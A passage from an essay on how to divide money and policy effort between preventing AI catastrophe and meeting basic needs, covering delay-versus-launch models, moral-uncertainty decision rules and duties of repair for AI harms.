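Such rules may also protect basic needs, depending on their scope. An auditor who checks only whether a model can help build a weapon will not notice that a hospital's risk score fails to flag sick Black patients. A duty to report serious incidents would not cover Telangana's cancelled ration cards if it applied only to the companies that build the most advanced models. Governments could extend that duty to cover any system used to decide who gets food, income or treatment.

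Making companies pay for the damage they cause works better against ordinary harms than against catastrophes. If a company worth $100 billion has to pay $1 billion for wrongly denied care, it has a strong reason to fix its software. If its system causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay at most 1% of that, and after human extinction it could pay nothing. Liability law therefore needs support from rules that apply before a disaster.

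Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making the models safe will not be enough. Backup power and food reserves would help people after an AI-assisted attack or a storm. But resilience is less useful against a superintelligent system that can anticipate and defeat people's defences, so its value depends partly on which catastrophe someone expects.

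Policies that both sides support may also be too weak for the most dangerous systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours starting with transparency laws, which would supply the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, which leaves little time for stricter rules.

Other measures create a more direct conflict between the two aims. Banning the free release of advanced models might keep dangerous ones from people who would misuse them. Richards and colleagues warn that a ban could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies dominate the market. Clinics and charities that rely on free models could then face higher costs.

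### What a delay costs in lives

Slowing AI down is the clearest conflict, since extra time for safety research also means a longer wait for any benefits.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent all these deaths, each year of delay would allow up to 62 million of them, or 0.75% of the world's population. A one-year delay would save more people now alive than would die because of it if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

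Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only people now alive but supports launching sooner. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 more years. Launching at once then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 people in every 100 for certain so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept.

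The practical choice is usually between launching now and launching later. In Bostrom's basic timing model, waiting is worthwhile as long as

$$k\,r > h\,(1-r) - m$$

Here $r$ is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and $k$ is the rate at which safety research shrinks it. The annual death rate is $h$ before a launch and $m$ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. The left side is how fast waiting reduces the risk, and the right side is roughly the rate at which people die while waiting for a launch that would have succeeded.

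Bostrom sets the annual death rate, $h$, at 1 in 40, or 2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life. That is more than three times the actual rate, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The table recalculates the best delay for a starting risk of 20%, using a death rate of 1%, which is slightly above the actual rate to allow for people aging during the delay.

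| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Best delay, 2.5% death rate | Best delay, 1% death rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this change lengthens the delay from months to more than eight years. But if the starting risk is 5% and research cuts it at the same rate, launching at once is best in both versions.

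In a more detailed model, Bostrom often favours moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing for a few months or years before its full release. Researchers would probably learn most once they could study the finished system. Bostrom says these calculations do not by themselves support a particular policy.

### How much safety a year could buy

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates all software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, which the AI Futures Project expects to last 18 months. In the model, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of it.

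Gan tests an alternative in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule no more than a year late. Because the company's computing power quadruples in a year, after a year's wait it can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety work. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but that loss includes everything they would have received in the first two years.

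Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% is about 90 times the 0.75-point reduction needed to justify a year's delay. But Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces danger. If the group's judgements are right, 7.5 months of safety research is enough to keep the risk below about 1% a month, and customers lose only 4.1% of five-year value. If the research is less than 57% as productive as those judgements imply, no policy in the model can keep the risk that low without delaying AI by more than a year.

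Faster growth could also make people richer, and they may disagree about how much danger that is worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones finds that someone who values every doubling of income equally would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for enormous gains in consumption. If the value of extra income falls faster than that as people get richer, the acceptable risk drops to about 2% or less.

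### Would people in need want AI sooner?

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain, and many cannot wait long. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would then favour speed. It could instead favour delay if about 70 years counts as a full life, because a failed launch would take decades from the young that older people have already had. Bostrom rejects this idea of a full life. He argues that long lives seem less valuable now mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness.

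The argument for speed also depends on poor people receiving the benefits. For example, a treatment might extend a woman's remaining life from 40 years to 60. If she is certain to get it, an immediate launch raises her life expectancy if the extinction risk is below 33%. If she has only a 10% chance of getting it, the risk must be below 5%. Workers who expect to lose their wages to automation also have reason to prefer delay. People at risk of going without basic necessities could therefore reasonably favor either speed or delay.

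They would also lose less under some kinds of slowdown. Gan describes an AI Futures Project option in which companies stop improving their most advanced models and use all their computing power to serve customers. Clinics and farmers could then use existing AI more while they waited for better systems. A regulator that preferred to use that computing power for safety research could reserve a small share for hospitals and weather forecasts.

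A badly designed pause could delay the benefits without reducing the danger. Bostrom warns that AI development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. If computers kept improving during the pause, AI progress could also be dangerously sudden afterwards. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so a longer pause would probably require an international agreement.

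## Dividing effort when moral theories disagree

A donor can find the longtermist argument fairly convincing and still suspect that hungry people should come first. More research on AI would not remove that doubt, because it concerns which moral theory is right. Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty and have proposed several rules for acting under it.

### Acting on the likeliest theory

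The simplest rule is for the donor to follow the theory in which she has the most credence, meaning the one she thinks most likely to be right. Suppose she has 40% credence in longtermism, 30% in sufficientarianism and 30% in contractualism. Under this rule she gives all her money to preventing catastrophe, although she has 60% credence in theories that, as she reads them, put basic needs first. The result also depends on how she counts theories. If she splits longtermism into two versions at 20% each, neither version ranks first and her money goes to basic needs, though her beliefs have not changed.

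She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, which here is helping people in need. But that ignores how wrong each option might be. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd illustrates this problem with an example in which two theories score three options.

| Option | Score on theory with 51% credence | Score on theory with 49% credence | Weighted average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
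| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

Option A is the most likely to be best, but it has a 49% chance of being terrible. Most people would choose option B, which is nearly the best under both theories. In this debate, option B might be a network of clinics that treats poor patients and detects new epidemics.

### Averaging, and how one theory can swamp the rest

The weighted average in the table is called expected choiceworthiness. Each score measures how strong the moral reasons for an option are if a theory is right, and the donor weights that score by her credence in the theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend choosing the option with the highest average. The donor then handles doubt about ethics much as she handles doubt about facts when she calculates expected value.

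The scores need a common scale, and there may not be one. A utilitarian and a sufficientarian might agree on the value of feeding one hungry child, which would give them a shared unit. A contractualist compares individual claims without adding them up, so there is no total to convert into that unit.

Even with a common scale, one theory's stakes can be high enough to determine how all the effort is divided. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, $100 of AI safety work saves a trillion future lives, while $100 of bednets saves 0.025 lives now. A donor who gave longtermism a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right would still expect the AI safety work to save one life, 40 times as many as the bednets. Strict sufficientarianism can dominate in the same way, but in favor of basic needs. It gives them lexical priority, which makes its stakes in effect infinite, so even the smallest credence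 in it is enough to put them first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses possible fixes, all of which have drawbacks. A donor could ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off is arbitrary and many small risks can add up to a large one. She could cap the total value at stake, but then saving one more person counts for less because she has already saved others. She could also rescale the theories so that their scores vary equally, but the result depends on which options she includes. Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* proposes asking how much she would want an option if the theory were true, instead of using the theory's own numbers. Someone who would not want a trillion lives a thousand times as much as a billion could then avoid letting the theory with the largest numbers decide her choice,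 though a longtermist would say that she had not fully imagined the theory being true.

### A budget of $100 million

How a budget divides also depends on how quickly extra money loses its effect. Let $w$ be the donor's credence in putting prevention first and $x$ the share of the budget that prevention gets. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of spending on a cause does the same amount of good. With equal stakes on both sides, the donor should maximise

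$$w\ln x + (1-w)\ln(1-x)$$

At the best split, moving a dollar either way gains nothing, so $w/x = (1-w)/(1-x)$, which gives $x = w$. A donor with 40% credence in prevention should spend $40 million on it and $60 million on basic needs. If prevention's stakes are $k$ times as high, its share rises to $kw/(kw+1-w)$. The table shows how the same donor's split changes.

| Assumption | Prevention | Basic needs |
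|---|---:|---:|
| Logarithmic returns, equal stakes | $40m | $60m |
| Logarithmic returns, prevention's stakes 10 times as high | $87m | $13m |
| Logarithmic returns, prevention's stakes 1,000 times as high | $99.85m | $0.15m |
| Good done rises with the square root of spending, equal stakes | $31m | $69m |
| Linear returns, equal stakes | $0 | $100m |
| Linear returns, prevention's stakes twice as high | $100m | $0 |
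| Basic needs have lexical priority | $0 | $100m |

If returns are linear, each dollar given to a cause does as much good as the one before, so the best use of the first dollar is also the best use of the rest. Lloyd's main example has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Under each theory, a dollar for the favoured cause is worth five times as much as a dollar for the other. Giving everything to health has an expected value of 340, compared with 308 for a 60–40 split.

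Linear returns are realistic for a small donor, whose gift is too small to fully fund either cause's best projects. Logarithmic returns suit a large funder better, but they depend on total spending on a cause, not just one funder's. If others already give $1 billion to basic needs and $10 million to prevention, this donor should put her whole $100 million into prevention, because prevention's share of the total would still be far below 40%.

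Under lexical priority for basic needs, catastrophe prevention gets nothing until every shortfall has been reduced as far as possible. If the 811 million people below the World Bank's poverty line were each a dollar a day short, closing the gap would cost about $300 billion a year, so none of a $100 million fund would go to prevention. That changes if the shortfalls a catastrophe would cause also count.

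### Winning the next dollar without deserving most of the money

The same arithmetic applies to the world's total spending. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) argue that the usual case for longtermism supports only a minimal version, in which philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to reducing existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism holds that many different kinds of project can greatly improve the far future, that the far future matters most in nearly all decisions, and that this would remain true even if more than half of world output already went to improving it.

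To show how far apart these views are, Greaves and Tarsney assume that the world spends 0.001% of its output, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk, and that the next dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as giving it to someone living on $500 a year. With logarithmic returns, a dollar would do equal good in either use once spending on risk reduction rose tenfold, to 0.01% of output. Giving everyone in the world $500 would take 4% of output, 400 times as much. The best division of all output therefore keeps that ratio of 400 to 1, with just under 0.25% going to risk reduction. The table extends the calculation to larger advantages.

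| Good done by the next dollar of prevention, relative to cash for the very poor | Best share of world output for prevention |
|---:|---:|
| 10 times | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

In every row, the next dollar does more good if spent on prevention, but prevention should get most of the money only in the last. On the optimistic estimate of $360 per life saved, AI safety is about 12 times as cost-effective as good health programmes, which GiveWell rates at 6 or more times cash transfers. AI safety is therefore roughly 75 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and its best share of output is just under 2%, a huge increase from $1 billion a year. The calculation assumes that everyone shares the remaining output equally, so it doesn't justify today's distribution of income.

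Greaves and Tarsney think some longtermists believe the advantage is 10 to 1 or less, while others believe it is 10,000 to 1 or more. They find this whole range reasonable, largely because estimates of the future population differ so much. They also doubt that a society could keep spending most of its output on safety while its people lived on rice and beans, since it would probably face burnout and a backlash.

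### Bargains between theories

Another approach treats the theories as parties to a negotiation. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a market instead. Each theory has an imagined agent who owns a share of the budget equal to one's credence in that theory, and agents can make deals that benefit them both. If they find none, the donor with 40% credence in prevention spends 40% of the budget on it, whatever the returns.

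Deals between moral theories help when two donations would cancel out. A donor might be torn between a theory that favours faster AI, for the sake of people who are sick now, and one that favours delay. If she gives half her money to lobbyists on each side, she may achieve nothing, and both theories rank buying bednets higher. For a similar case, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If bednets are worth 3 points to each side, spending everything on them scores 3 × 3 = 9, while the cancelling donations score 0.

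Multiplying all of one theory's scores by a trillion multiplies every product by a trillion, so their order stays the same. Enormous stakes under one theory therefore cannot override the other theories. But a donor also cannot respond when the stakes really are higher. If she learns that a catastrophe would be a thousand times worse than she thought, prevention still gets 40%, unless her credences change or the agents find a better deal.

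Bargaining also works less well when a choice cannot be divided. A regulator either licenses a dangerous AI model or refuses. Where the agents cannot agree, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery with odds equal to the credences, or choosing the option most likely to win it. With the lottery, a regulator who is 90% sure that a licence would be wrong still has a 10% chance of granting it. Choosing the most likely winner avoids that risk but ignores how bad a mistake would be, as does picking the option most likely to be right.

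### Worldview budgets in practice

Coefficient Giving divides its money between worldviews, or sets of moral and practical assumptions, a practice it calls worldview diversification. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four, which focus on global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and the wellbeing of animals as well as people. The foundation weighs how credible it finds each one but has no precise formula, and it accepts that the resulting split will not maximise impact by any single standard.

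Coefficient Giving acknowledges a good argument against dividing its money among worldviews. An investor spreads money to avoid ruin, but a charity that backs the wrong cause does not go bankrupt, so it could put everything behind its best guess. The foundation replies that it lacks a neutral way to decide between values, and that the best projects under any one worldview soon run out. It thinks smaller donors can reasonably focus on one area.

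Separate budgets can leave better opportunities unfunded. *Eric Dalva's quick takes* opposes Coefficient Giving's decision to give more to GiveWell. It argues that, under a wide range of beliefs, donations to AI, biosecurity and several other fields have a much higher expected return over ten years. If Dalva is right about the returns and the fields share a common measure of good, the separate budgets lead to more deaths. Without a common measure, though, comparing returns already favours some worldviews over others.

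The research organisation Rethink Priorities launched a fund in May 2026 that makes such comparisons explicitly. Its model scores eight charitable funds under several worldviews, then divides an assumed $200 million among them in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as it receives more. The model repeats this division under nine rules, including Nash bargaining, and takes a weighted average of the results. Averaging is a practical response to uncertainty about the rules, but the weights are still judgements. One commenter worried that the researchers' backgrounds leaned towards animal welfare and catastrophic risk. According to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund had distributed just over $700,000 after its first round.

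### Enough for everyone as a hedge

A government that is unsure what justice requires may have good reason to guarantee everyone enough, even if it doubts sufficientarianism. For example, it might give 40% credence to a libertarian view on which redistributive taxes are wrong and 60% to an egalitarian view on which inequality is wrong. If the libertarian view is right, taking $1,000 from a comfortable person counts as 10 points of wrong. If the egalitarian view is right, leaving a hungry person without that money counts as 50 points, while leaving a comfortable person slightly poorer than the neighbours counts as only 5.

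The expected wrong of the tax is 0.4 × 10 = 4 points. Leaving someone hungry has a higher expected wrong, 0.6 × 50 = 30, so the government should tax to prevent hunger. The smaller inequality has a lower expected wrong than the tax, 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the government should stop redistributing once everyone has enough. Different credences would move the threshold.

This is a good argument for a minimum income or a food programme, but it does not show that either should take priority over preventing catastrophe. It relies on averaging across theories, and none of the theories in the example gives the far future enormous weight. If longtermism were included, even a small credence in it could dominate the average.

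### What the makers of AI owe

These rules all assume that the money can be spent on any cause. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg owes her the cost of treatment and cannot settle that debt by giving the same sum to a malaria charity, even if that would do more good. Likewise, if an insurer's software wrongly ends a patient's care, the insurer owes that patient a remedy, but a donor who had no part in the decision does not.

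Duties of repair cover only a small part of the world's deprivation, since most of it does not come from AI. It is also harder to say who owes what when someone loses a job to AI. A bakery that wins customers with better bread owes its rival nothing, and an employer who automates lawfully could argue that it likewise owes nothing to the workers it replaces. But if automation makes most people richer at the expense of a few, those few have a good claim to compensation. Taxing everyone who gains is probably a fairer way to pay for it than billing the company that wrote the software.

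Responsibility can also be shared. Posidex supplied the software behind the false match in Bismillah Bee's case, but Telangana chose to cancel ration cards without a hearing. The state therefore owes most of the remedy, starting with the rice it should have supplied.

An AI company that endangers everyone also has a special duty to prevent catastrophe. Van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, argues that research on when people may impose risks on others has neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is right. But on almost any theory, the company must fulfill its duty before a catastrophe happens, because compensation afterward would come too late. The company still has obligations to people its products have already harmed, even if it pays for safety research.

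### What governments owe their citizens

A donor may act on her private credences, but when a minister spends taxes, citizens who reject longtermism can reasonably ask why the minister's 40% credence in it should decide how their money is used. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, connect the study of moral uncertainty with the question of how states can justify their laws to citizens. Officials' powers are also limited. In Greaves and Tarsney's example, the courts or the rest of the government would block a transport minister who tried to give the transport budget to AI safety research.

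A government should meet some obligations before it compares causes. A family that qualifies for subsidised food should receive it even if the money could do more good elsewhere, and people who paid unlawful Robodebt demands should get their money back. Beyond such debts, a government's duty to its current citizens supports work on both basic needs and catastrophic risk, because citizens need food and healthcare and would also die in a global catastrophe. The same duty weakens the case for spending on distant generations and for helping hungry people abroad, who are usually much worse off than the poor in a rich country.

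### Aid that doesn't need AI

Donors who have harmed nobody may still have a duty to aid others. Greaves and Tarsney note that people who reject a duty to give away 99% of their income can still accept a duty to give a fair share. If a billion better-off people split the hypothetical $300 billion poverty bill, each would owe about $300 a year. Someone who had paid that could give the rest of her donations to catastrophe prevention without neglecting the poor. However, philosophers disagree about whether she must give more when others do not pay their share.

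Much of the best help for people in need has nothing to do with AI. Rethink Priorities' model includes two global health funds. GiveWell's supports a broad range of health and development programmes, and the other reduces exposure to lead. GiveWell thinks needs have grown since the 2025 aid cuts, and Coefficient Giving has launched a $165 million fund to help governments take over essential health services that aid used to pay for. Cheap AI monsoon forecasts might be as good a use of the money, but the case is weaker for an AI clinic assistant that has not yet measurably improved patients' health.

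The answer can be different for people who give their time. A software engineer who can find the coding error that cut hundreds of disabled people's home care may do more good by giving a month of work than by donating a month's salary.
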